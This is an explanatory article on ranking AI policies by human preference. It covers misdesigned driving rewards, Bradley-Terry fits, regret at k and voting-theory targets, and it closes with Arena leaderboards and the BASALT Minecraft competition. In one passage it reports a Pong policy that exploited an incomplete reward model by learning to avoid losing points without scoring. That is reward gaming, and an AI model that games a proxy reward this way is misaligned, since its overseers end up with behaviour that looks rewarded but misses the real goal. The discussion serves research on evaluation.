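# Ranking AI policies by human preference when the true objective is unknown

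## Policies, expected return and human preference

Ranking policies by human preference is a way to choose among AI systems when nobody can write a formula for what they should do. People compare what two systems produced for the same task and pick the better result. After many comparisons, the systems that tend to win rank highest, and a developer can use the ranking to decide which one to keep.

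The terms "policy" and "expected return" come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and collecting rewards. A policy is a rule, such as a trained model, that maps each situation to an action. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a response. Each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, counts here as a separate policy. A reward function assigns a number to each step a policy takes. The sum of those numbers over one run is the return, and the expected return is the average over all the runs the policy might produce. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write this as J(π) = E[G(τ)], where τ is one run of the policy π (a trajectory, or rollout) and G(τ) is its return. Evaluators can't observe J directly, so they estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the returns.

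Suppose a robot has to clear ten plates from a table and earns a reward of 1 for each plate that reaches the sink. Checkpoint A moves eight plates in half of its runs and six in the other half, so its expected return is 7. Checkpoint B moves nine plates every time, so its expected return is 9, but it knocks a glass to the floor in every third run. The owner may well prefer A despite its lower expected return. The true objective is whatever the deployer, here the owner, wants from the policy, whether or not anyone can write it down. In this case, it is a clear table, unbroken glasses and no puddles, all in reasonable time.

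### Missing, incomplete and wrong rewards

Sometimes no reward function is available. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings and it is not clear how to build one. In medicine, the difficulty is placing outcomes on a numerical scale. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues asked what number should represent a patient's death in a treatment-planning problem.

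More often, someone writes a reward that leaves things out. Driving involves progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the car, passenger comfort and the effects on everyone outside the car. If the reward counts progress but omits comfort, a policy isn't penalized for braking and swerving hard.

A reward function can also be plainly wrong. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail. For nine of the ten, they could compare the return of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with that of a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return. They also calculated how many kilometres per collision a policy must drive before its return exceeds that of staying parked. For all nine, including the other two, this threshold was lower than the estimated record of a drunk American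 driver aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest reward function, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver would have earned a higher return than staying parked. The drunk-driver figure is a rough estimate, and one of the nine reward functions came from a racing video game, but a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error.

In that review, people could say at once that staying parked was better than crashing, though few could have put a sensible number on either. Eight of the research teams described how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained policy looked satisfactory. These teams were already relying on human judgment of trained policies to decide when a reward was good enough, but informally and without a record.

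A more theoretical limit applies to Markov reward functions, which depend only on the current state and step, not on what came before. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some orderings over behaviours cannot be expressed by any such function. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives an example with two states. The only acceptable policy takes the second action in the left state and the first action in the right state. But a policy that takes the second action in the left state never reaches the right state, so its choice there cannot change its return. No reward can therefore separate the acceptable policy from one that differs only in the right state. A richer description of the state resolves this case. In practice, the driving rewards are the greater worry, since those failures came from ordinary design work.

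### Training on preferences and ranking by them

A preference here is one person's judgment that one output is better than another, or that the two are tied. A policy's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins against a stated opponent on a stated set of prompts or tasks. The rate depends on both the opponent and the prompts or tasks, so a policy that wins 60% of the time against a weak opponent on easy prompts may lose to a strong one on hard prompts. Win rate is one of several possible targets for a ranking.

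Human preferences can be used to train a policy or to rank finished policies, and the two uses are easy to confuse. The method of Christiano and colleagues is an example of training. People watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and chose the better clip. Those choices were used to train a reward model, which scores outputs to predict which ones people will prefer. The policy was trained to maximise the predicted reward while people continued to compare new clips.

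*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) combines reward-based training with preference-based evaluation. A language model writes candidate reward functions for a racing game, and reinforcement learning trains one policy on each function that passes a filter. A vision-language model then compares every pair of trained policies using video and driving data, and a human comments on the winner. Training and evaluation are separate within each round, but the winner and the comment shape the next round's reward functions. Much earlier, Busa-Fekete and colleagues used a similar method, an evolutionary search that selected the best policies through pairwise comparisons of their runs. They noticed that the search needed only the order of the candidates, not their exact values.

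The separation matters because a reward model is a poor measure of the quality of a policy trained against it. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the policy was optimized for that part. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the same volley repeated endlessly.

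The same 2017 work distinguished quantitative from qualitative evaluation, a distinction that still organises the subject. The quantitative evaluation assumed that a known reward function generates a person's preferences, so that the person prefers whichever clip has the larger total reward. The experimenters hid that reward from the agent during training, then used it to grade the result. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward visible. The qualitative evaluation was for goals with no reward function, where Christiano and colleagues noted the method would be useful in practice. They stated a goal in plain language, asked a person how well the behaviour met it, and published videos. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons in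 less than an hour.

The backflip is a convincing demonstration but a weak evaluation, because the researchers supplied the feedback themselves and a video of a backflip doesn't show whether the last checkpoint was better than the one before it. Later work reported counts instead of videos. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) has no single true reward for scoring its policies, so it samples 1,000 trajectories from each of two policies and reports how often one is preferred to the other. *R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) ranks robot policies by preferences over videos of their runs, partly because a success count treats a smooth grasp and a fumbled one with a retry as equal. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) still follows the learning half of the 2017 method when the true preference is unknown,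 fitting three preference models to 100,000 comparisons drawn from 500 recorded runs.

### Where the comparisons come from

The most direct source is new human judgment. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI on professional work, had experts compare unlabelled deliverables from models and from human professionals. Each model received nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, almost 2,000 in total, and each comparison took over an hour on average. *RoboArena* (2025) applies pairwise comparison to robots in the real world.

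That expense is the reason to reuse stored comparisons. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, asked whether human feedback on one model's responses could be used to evaluate another model. The model that produced the stored responses is called the logging policy. One of their methods weights each stored judgment by how likely the new policy is to produce those responses, relative to the logging policy. If the new policy is three times as likely to produce them, the judgment counts three times. The estimate becomes noisy when the two policies behave very differently.

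The remaining source is automated judges. These include reward models and AI judges, which are language or vision models prompted to compare or grade outputs in place of a person. Either kind can be trusted only as far as it has been checked against people. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a grader that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports that an AI judge matched the experts' verdict in 23 of 32 GDPval comparisons, or 72%, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. On Wang and colleagues' robot videos, which came from a simulator calibrated to the real robot, eight AI judges agreed with the human majority on about 92% of pairs.

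A judge's agreement rate does not establish whether its ranking of the policies is correct. Random mistakes move every win rate toward one half but preserve the order of the policies. The same number of mistakes can put the wrong policy first if the judge is biased toward one policy's style.

### The Bradley-Terry model

With more than two policies, somebody has to combine many pairwise results into one list. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy a single strength score. If policy A has score a and policy B has score b, then

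P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b))).

Suppose a is 1.2 and b is 0.4. The difference is 0.8, exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, and 1/1.45 is about 0.69, so A should win about 69 comparisons in 100. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, since only the difference enters the formula. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded wins and losses most probable.

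The model also predicts results for pairs that no judge has compared. If a third policy C has a score of −0.4, A should beat it about 83% of the time. This prediction assumes that the policies fall on a single scale from weak to strong. Busa-Fekete and colleagues pointed out that preferences between policies can form a cycle, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, and no three scores can reproduce that.

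Wang and colleagues use the formula this way, giving each policy one score. Christiano and colleagues applied it to single clips, scoring each clip by adding up the rewards that the reward model predicts for its steps. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, so the predicted chance that the person chooses the higher-scoring clip never exceeds 95%, however large the gap in scores.

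### Rank correlation and regret at k

Researchers can test a ranking by comparing it with the true order in a case where that order is known. A rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Kendall's version subtracts the number of policy pairs in the wrong order from the number in the right order, then divides by the total number of pairs. Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of rank positions.

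Regret at k more closely measures what a developer stands to lose. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Paine, Paduraru and colleagues, 2020) addresses the case of a developer who trains many policies, ranks them without running them, and then tries the top k in the real environment. Regret at k is the true value of the best policy in the whole set minus that of the best policy among those k.

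Suppose five policies, P1 to P5, have true values of 70, 60, 50, 40 and 30.

| Ranking | Order, best first | Kendall correlation | Regret at 1 | Regret at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top two swapped | P2, P1, P3, P4, P5 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Lower four reversed | P1, P5, P4, P3, P2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Five policies make ten pairs. A ranking that swaps the top two gets nine pairs right and one wrong, so it scores 0.8, but a developer who ships the first policy on the list ships the second-best one. Reversing the lower four instead lowers the score to −0.2, because only the four pairs that include P1 are right and the other six are wrong, yet the developer still ships the best policy. A developer with enough money to try the top two policies would find P1 with either ranking.

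*Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2022) gives a sharper example with ten policies. One ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.76 but puts the best policy fifth, while another has a correlation of −0.02 but puts the best policy first. Correlation suits studies of which training settings help in general, because they need the whole order, but regret is the better guide for picking one model to release.

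The robot study illustrates both measures with real data. Six of the eight AI judges reached a Spearman correlation of 0.943 with the order of real-world success rates, which for six policies is the result of swapping one pair of neighbours. Much of the order was easy to find, because the three best policies succeeded at least seven times as often as any of the other three. The judges disagreed about which of the top two policies was better. Those two succeeded in 65.7% and 63.6% of real trials, so choosing the less successful one gives a regret of about two percentage points in success rate. But Wang and colleagues hold that success rate misses part of what people value in a robot's movements, so people might still prefer the policy with slightly fewer successes.

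Computing regret requires the policies' true values. Paine and colleagues obtained these by running 256 policies per task in simulation, for 100 episodes each, with a known reward. When the true objective can't be written down, nobody can compute regret, so trust in a preference ranking has to come from cases where a known reward or a measurable outcome could stand in for that objective.

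## Choosing what the ranking should measure

The same votes can rank different policies first under different definitions of "best". A developer should choose a definition before collecting votes, since some definitions need information that a vote doesn't contain.

### Five targets

Let p(i, j) be the probability that a randomly chosen person, on a randomly chosen prompt, prefers policy i's output to policy j's, with a tie counting as half a win. Let u(i) be the latent reward of policy i's output, meaning the value the person places on it, which nobody observes directly.

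| Target | Formula | The best policy is the one that |
|---|---|---|
| Mean latent reward | V(i) = E[u(i)] | has the highest average value |
| Win rate against a reference r | W(i) = p(i, r) | most often beats one fixed opponent |
| Borda score | B(i) = average of p(i, j) over all rivals j | most often beats a randomly chosen rival |
| Condorcet winner | p(i, j) > 1/2 for every rival j | beats each rival in a head-to-head vote |
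| Von Neumann winner | weights w(i), adding up to 1, with Σ w(i) p(i, j) ≥ 1/2 for every j | is a random mixture that no rival beats on average |

Mean latent reward corresponds to expected return when the reward exists only in people's heads. The reference in the second row is often an older model. Borda and Condorcet were eighteenth-century French voting theorists. The last target comes from game theory, and *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) proposed it for choosing among policies. Mean latent reward depends on how much better one output is than another, while the other four targets depend only on p.

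### How often and by how much

Suppose policy A always gets a reward of 6, while policy C gets 7 90% of the time and −50 otherwise. C wins 90% of comparisons against A, but its mean reward is 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 50 = 1.3. A developer would therefore ship C if they ranked the policies by win rate, but A if they ranked them by mean reward.

The size of the disaster has no effect on the win rate. C's mean falls below A's once the bad outcome is worse than −3, but C would still win 90% of comparisons if the bad outcome were −5,000. In a hundred comparisons the judges would see about ten disasters, and each would count as one loss, the same as a loss over a clumsy sentence. Collecting more votes would only make the 90% estimate more precise. A Bradley-Terry fit to these two policies would put C ahead by 2.2 points, the score gap that corresponds to a 90% chance of winning.

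Scoring both policies against a common reference doesn't fix this, and it also makes the ranking depend on the reference. A wins every comparison against a reference that always returns 5 and none against one that always returns 6.5, while C wins 90% against either. A therefore ranks above C with the first reference and below it with the second, although neither policy has changed.

### Majorities and averages

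The same thing happens across people. Suppose 60% of users value policy A at 1 and policy B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 0.9. If everyone votes for the policy they value more, A wins 60 to 40. But B has the higher mean value, 0.9 against 0.6, because each user in the majority gains only 0.1 from having A instead of B, while each user in the minority loses 0.9.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic example. A company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers. Most of these customers come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Leaving it out makes the answers slightly better for most users and much worse for those who need the grant to afford college.

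They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgment but doesn't appear in the data, such as who the judge is or what instructions the judge followed. They proved that, when hidden context is present and every pair is equally likely to be compared, a Bradley-Terry fit orders the options by Borda score. They also showed that the Borda score in effect replaces each person's value for an option with the option's percentile in that person's ranking of all the options, then averages the percentiles. A favourite that is slightly better than the alternatives therefore gets the same percentile as one that is vastly better.

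The Borda order matches the order of mean values when the variation around each option's mean is independent and follows the same distribution for every option. Policies A and C in the disaster example break that condition, since A never varies and C occasionally collapses. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that without some such condition, no method that receives only comparisons can always recover the order of the means, even from unlimited data. They also constructed a case where the option with the higher mean wins every head-to-head majority vote, but the fitted Bradley-Terry scores rank the options differently.

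These results assume that people always choose what they value more once the hidden context is fixed. Real choices are noisier, which can help the ranking. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user follows a personal Bradley-Terry model in which the gap between the two options' values is multiplied by a factor β. Values lie between 0 and 1, and a larger β means that the user picks the more valued option more reliably. Take the 60/40 example with β = 5. The majority values the two policies almost equally, so it picks A only 62% of the time, while the minority picks B 99% of the time. A then wins about 38% of all votes, and B correctly comes first. With β = 50, the majority picks A 99% of the time and A wins again. The winner changes at a β of about 16, where a member of the majority picks A five times in six. Win rates therefore carry some information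 about the intensity of preferences when people waver over small differences, but very little when people choose reliably even then.

Gölz and colleagues measure the remaining loss with a quantity from voting theory called distortion. It is the best achievable average value divided by the average value of what the voting rule selects, in the worst case over possible populations. If each user contributes one comparison and there are many options, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

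(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

With β = 5 the bound is about 2.5. It comes from a population in which about 2.5% of users value one special policy at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 97.5% value the special policy at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. Every pair of policies then splits the vote evenly, so the votes don't show that the special policy has a mean value of about 0.025 and the others about 0.010.

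The von Neumann winner attains this bound exactly. The Borda score does worse. When β is large, its distortion is at least about β, roughly double the optimum, and Gölz and colleagues could only prove an upper limit that grows with the square of β. They apply this result to Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers and a Bradley-Terry fit produces the ranking. The top model there could in principle be about β times less useful to the average visitor than another model on the list. Under some schedules for choosing which pairs to show, the gap has no limit, and Arena does show new and highly ranked models more often. These are worst cases over hypothetical populations. They show that a ranking could be badly wrong even with perfect data, but don't estimate how wrong any actual ranking is.

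A developer can look for signs of hidden disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted a model that gives each output a distribution of values instead of a single score, then computed r², the share of the total variation that comes from differences between outputs. The rest comes from hidden context. They used a dataset in which judges labelled half of the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. When they fitted one version of the model to each half separately, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness. On the combined data it fell to 0.53, even though the model's input didn't include which instruction each judge had followed. The method assumes a shape for the distribution, so a low r² is better used as a reason to examine the disputed outputs than as a measure of how far the ranking is from one based on mean values.

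### Cycles and copies

There may be no Condorcet winner even with only three groups of users. Suppose 40% of users rank three policies X, Y, Z from best to worst, 35% rank them Y, Z, X, and 25% rank them Z, X, Y. Each user's ranking is consistent, but majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

| Policy | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 65% | 40% | 52.5% |
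| Y | 35% | – | 75% | 55% |
| Z | 60% | 25% | – | 42.5% |

Majorities of users prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so whichever policy the developer ships, a majority would prefer another. Y has the highest Borda score, even though nearly two thirds of users prefer X to Y.

The von Neumann winner always exists because it is the solution of a symmetric two-player game in which each player picks a policy, possibly at random, and the payoff is the margin by which that policy wins. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that some random mixture of policies never loses on average. Here the mixture picks X 50% of the time, Y 20% and Z 30%, and it wins half of its comparisons against each of the three. Y gets the smallest share even though it has the best Borda score. If a field does have a Condorcet winner, the mixture puts all its weight on that policy.

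The targets also differ in how they treat copies of a policy. If the field gains a second policy that behaves just like X and ties with it, X averages 51.7% against its three rivals and Y averages 48.3%. The Borda winner therefore changes from Y to X, even though the copy adds no new behaviour. In the von Neumann mixture, the two copies split the half that X had. Dudík and colleagues point out that a large set of policies may contain many duplicates. For example, neighbouring checkpoints from the same training run often behave almost alike, so a developer who saves twenty checkpoints from one run and two from another gives the first run more weight in any average over the field.

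Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, demonstrate the effect on Elo, the chess rating system, which uses the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. In their example, the strongest of three agents beats the middle one 55% of the time and the weakest 90%, and the middle agent beats the weakest 52%. After they add copies of the middle agent to make ten, Elo predicts that the strongest beats the weakest only 63% of the time. Elo can also miss a Condorcet winner. In a made-up pentathlon, one agent wins a majority of events against each of its two rivals, yet Elo gives it the same rating as one of them. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) reports that Elo may even rank another agent first.

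If one policy wins on a set of coding tasks and on a separate set of writing tasks, it seems obvious that it should win on both sets together. The Borda rule guarantees this, but a rule that always selects a Condorcet winner can guarantee it only by using randomness. Lanctot and colleagues favour the von Neumann mixture, which voting theorists call a maximal lottery, because it has both properties and is immune to copies.

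The mixture doesn't rank the policies from best to worst. Lanctot and colleagues sort them into tiers by removing the policies in the mixture, solving the game again for the remainder, and repeating. In the example above, all three policies land in the top tier, so the tiers don't help a deployer who needs a single model. A deployer who could run all three might do better to let users choose than to assign one at random.

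### One ranking or several

If users can choose their own model, the top few places in the ranking should instead include something for everyone. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, show that win rates are not enough to ensure this. In their example, 60% of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. They also construct a second population, made up of ten equal groups, in which every pair of models has the same win rate as in the first. A Bradley-Terry fit ranks the models from a to f in both populations. The top three, a, b and c, include every user's favourite in the second population, but in the first they are the three models that 40% of users like least.

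Their remedy is a condition called local stability. A shortlist of k models is locally stable if, for every model left off it, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. The shortlist a, b, c fails in the first population, because 40% of users prefer f to all three and the limit is 33%. Haghtalab and colleagues simulated users whose tastes cluster around the 20 largest prompt categories in public Arena data. With tightly clustered tastes, the Bradley-Terry ranking violated the condition for shortlists of four and five models, while their two methods satisfied it at every length. Those methods have to choose which pairs each user sees as the votes come in, so they can't be used directly on stored votes. The condition can help a company that offers a menu of models, but it can't help choose a single checkpoint, because the limit for a shortlist of one is 100% of users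 and every model meets it.

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, looked for real groups in the same Arena data, which held about 89,000 decisive votes on 52 models in 116 languages. They fitted separate rankings by language, language family, task and combinations of these. Language mattered much more than task. The top five models in the global ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average when the ranking used votes from only one language family, and one of them, Grok-4, came last among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages. They count a vote as covered by a ranking if the ranking gave the actual winner a high enough probability. At the same threshold, a set of five rankings covered over 96% of votes and the global ranking covered 21%.

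That contrast is less impressive than it looks because a vote counts as covered if any one of the five rankings predicted it, and the choice among the five comes after the vote is known. Two exactly opposite rankings with wide gaps between scores would cover every vote, even if the votes were cast by coin toss. Moondra and colleagues also scored the subgroup rankings on the same votes used to fit them, and they accepted groups with as few as 50 votes to rank up to 52 models. Language groups did produce wider score gaps than random groups of votes, which suggests that some of the structure is real. But the data don't identify voters, so they can't be used to distinguish disagreement between people from one person's inconsistency.

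Even with a single population of users, the mix of prompts is part of the target. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorted the 135,634 judgments in this dataset by topic and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI development. Over 1,000 prompts were bare greetings, and voters still named a winner in 79% of those. The order of the models changed from topic to topic. Suppose, for example, that a policy wins 60% of coding comparisons against a reference and 45% of the rest. It narrowly loses overall if 30% of the prompts are about coding, with a win rate of 49.5%, but narrowly wins if half are, with 52.5%. Jung and colleagues built an interface that lets users choose topics and set their weights. For a deployer with a known use, such as a tutoring service, reweighting takes little effort and removes one arbitrary choice from the target.

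### What a choice between two behaviours reveals

So far a vote has stood for whichever output the judge values more. With behaviour that unfolds over time, it is less clear what the judge is valuing. The usual assumption, as in the work of Christiano and colleagues, is that people compare the clips' total rewards, known as partial returns. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people compare regret instead. The regret of a clip is the amount by which its decisions fall short of the best possible behaviour. (This is a different quantity from regret at k.) In a task without chance events,

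regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end)),

where V* is the total future reward that an ideal policy would collect from a given state. Both theories use the Bradley-Terry formula. One puts the difference in partial returns into it, and the other puts in the difference in regret with the sign reversed.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per step and starts five steps from its destination, so V*(start) = −5. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in another it drives two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either. The first clip ends three steps from the destination, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model predicts that people choose the first clip 98% of the time. Knox and colleagues also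 compare a car speeding towards a wall, in a clip that ends just before the crash, with a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. Partial return favours the first car because nothing bad has happened to it yet.

To test whether the regret model or the partial return model fits people better, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and taught them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and roads, coins and roadblocks changed the total by a dollar or two. Subjects played some rounds and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Removing people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects. The regret model's prediction error on held-out data, measured by cross-entropy, was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin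 toss. This means the regret model typically gave the subject's actual choice a probability of about 57%, compared with about 54% for partial return and 50% for the coin toss.

Regret predicts people's choices better than partial return does, but neither model predicts individual choices well. A second analysis gives stronger evidence that people consider more than the reward within the clip. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, subjects still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position. The experiment favoured both models because subjects had learned the reward function in dollars beforehand, which people judging a chatbot or a household robot have not done.

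For ranking policies, the distinction matters most when judges see short clips or when chance affects the outcome. The two models make identical predictions if both runs start in the same state, continue to the end and involve no chance, so showing judges complete runs removes much of the ambiguity. Complete runs also avoid a problem with short clips. Under the partial-return model, adding 2 points to the reward for every step doesn't change preferences between clips of equal length, but it can reverse the ranking of policies. For example, at −1 per step, a policy that reaches its goal in 5 steps scores −5 and one that wanders for 20 steps scores −20. After the addition, they score +5 and +20.

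The problem of the rare disaster returns when outcomes depend on chance. Knox and colleagues consider a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that wins a prize half the time and loses 10 otherwise. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Judges who reliably prefer the outcome with more reward will rank a win above safety and safety above a loss in both cases, so we can't tell from their votes whether the gamble is wise. Judges who assess the decision would favour the gamble if the prize is 11, even when it loses, and favour safety if the prize is 9. A judge of this second kind who watched policy C return 7 would mark it down for the risk it took, but only if the judge knew the odds, which can't be learned from one successful run. The human experiment had no chance events, so we can't tell from it which kind of judge people are.

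### Preference as the objective itself

A more radical response is to stop looking for a reward behind the votes. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* does this with a framework called the Markov decision contest. In place of a reward it has a preference margin M, which states how strongly one situation and action is preferred to another, with M(z, z′) = −M(z′, z). Each policy π has an occupancy x(z), the long-run share of time it spends in each combination z of situation and action. A policy π is optimal if, for every other policy π′,

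Σ x(z) x′(z′) M(z, z′) ≥ 0,

where x′ is the occupancy of π′ and the sum runs over all pairs z and z′. In words, a randomly chosen moment from π is on average at least as good as a randomly chosen moment from any rival. This is the von Neumann winner again, now for behaviour over time.

Ordinary reward maximisation is the special case M(z, z′) = r(z) − r(z′). The general form also permits cyclic preferences, which can arise within one person as well as across groups. For example, someone who compares robots on position, speed and stability, and prefers whichever is better on two of the three, can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Optimal policies exist even with such cycles, under a standard condition that rules out behaviour getting stuck in separate parts of the environment. These policies may need to be random, but they never need to depend on the past. They are also no harder to compute,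 in the technical sense, than in the reward-based problem. With 10 states and 4 actions there are over a million deterministic policies, but finding an optimal policy reduces to solving a linear program with 51 variables.

A developer who accepts preference as the objective must still choose whether to measure how often one policy beats another or by how much. Suppose each run of A and C from the disaster example is one moment. A beats C by 6 − 1.3 = 4.7 if the margin M is the difference in reward, but C beats A by 0.4 if M is the win probability minus one half. The contest is well defined with either margin, but pairwise votes supply only the one based on win probability.

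The best argument for treating preference as the goal is that the alternative depends on numbers nobody has. Calling B better than A in the 60/40 example assumes that a value of 0.9 means the same amount for one person as for another. Win rates don't need that assumption. They also give everyone an equal say, whereas an average of values gives the most weight to whoever feels most strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues use their Pell Grant case to argue for counting how strongly people feel, but they concede that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Votes can still be manipulated, though, since under the Borda rule a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

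The case for treating preference as evidence starts with people's mistakes about what they want. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who picks her favourite of three routes 90% of the time and otherwise confuses it with the runner-up. When an app hides the runner-up, she picks her favourite every time. Her tastes are the same in both cases, so the 10% of choices that go to the runner-up are errors. Judges can also lack information, and a patient may prefer a reassuring answer to one that mentions a danger.

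One way to test whether the win rate is the real goal is to imagine that voters later learn of a flaw they had missed and would change their votes. If the deployer would then regret having shipped the winner, the votes were only evidence about some other goal. For a chatbot's tone or an illustration's style, there may be no other goal, and the win rate on the right mix of users and prompts is a sensible target. For a medical assistant or a robot near people, the outcomes that matter most are rare and severe, and a win rate gives them almost no weight.

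A developer who takes the evidence view has to collect more than anonymous single votes. Gölz and colleagues note that if a person has fixed values and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, many repeated comparisons from that person would reveal those values up to a constant. A cruder method is to ask judges how much better the winner was and whether either output was unacceptable. This would have caught policy C, because judges would have marked its disastrous runs, one in ten, as unacceptable.

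## Comparing policies head to head with human judges

A flaw in the procedure for comparing two policies can consistently favour one of them, and collecting more votes then only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Most of the work therefore goes into removing such flaws before voting starts.

### From a task to a recorded vote

The evaluator first draws tasks at random from the mix the deployer cares about, and hides them from whoever trains the policies. A hand-picked set can favor one policy, and a policy tuned on the test tasks will look better than it is. The evaluator also picks each pair of policies at random, since a policy that meets only weak opponents will have a high win rate.

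Both policies need the same starting point, such as the same prompt or the same objects in the same places. Otherwise a policy can win because it got the easier task. Suppose half of a robot's scenes are easy and half are hard. Policy A succeeds in 90% of easy scenes and 20% of hard ones, while policy B succeeds in 80% and 10%. The judge prefers a success to a failure and calls everything else a tie. If each policy gets its own randomly drawn scene, A wins about 60% of the comparisons that aren't ties. If they share a scene, A wins 69%, because an easy scene helps both.

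Hiding the policies' names keeps judges from rewarding a famous brand or their own work. Order can also bias the comparison, because judges may lean towards the answer on the left, and a robot's second run may start with an object slightly out of place. If policy A always goes first, any advantage of going first is counted as quality. Randomising the order turns this bias into noise that favours neither policy.

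Judges also need instructions, ideally with examples of good and bad attempts. Without instructions, one judge may reward speed and another neatness, so the votes combine criteria in a way nobody intended. Without a tie option, judges who find two outputs equally good have to pick one at random, and that pick is recorded as a preference. If judges write a reason for each vote, the developer can later find out that a policy lost because its video froze, or that judges were rewarding length.

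Finally, the evaluator needs a rule for when to stop collecting comparisons. An evaluator who stops as soon as one policy pulls ahead may mistake a lucky streak for a real preference.

### BASALT

BASALT is a competition in Minecraft, a video game about exploring and building. *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) describes its four tasks, chosen because people can describe them in a paragraph but would struggle to express them as a reward function: find a cave; make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it; build a pen in a village and lure two animals into it; and build a house that matches the village without damaging anything. Participants received the descriptions and recordings of people doing the tasks, and submitted one trained agent per task.

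For each comparison, the organisers ran two agents in the same test world and showed both videos to a paid judge, who said which agent had done the task better. They planned for judges to read the task description and see some rated examples first. TrueSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, then estimated each agent's skill from the results, with a measure of uncertainty. The organisers planned to choose the most informative match-ups and to continue until the ranking was reasonably stable.

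In Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, the organisers report that this took thousands of comparisons. These are the scores of the top four of the ten teams, scaled so that the average agent gets about 0 on each task:

| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | mina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
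| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.71 |
| Animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.08 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Average of the four | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

KAIROS ranked first because of its score on the waterfall task. Without that task, its average would be −0.05, compared with 0.74 for obsidian and 0.69 for NotYourRL. The equal weighting of the four tasks therefore affected the final ranking at least as much as the judges did.

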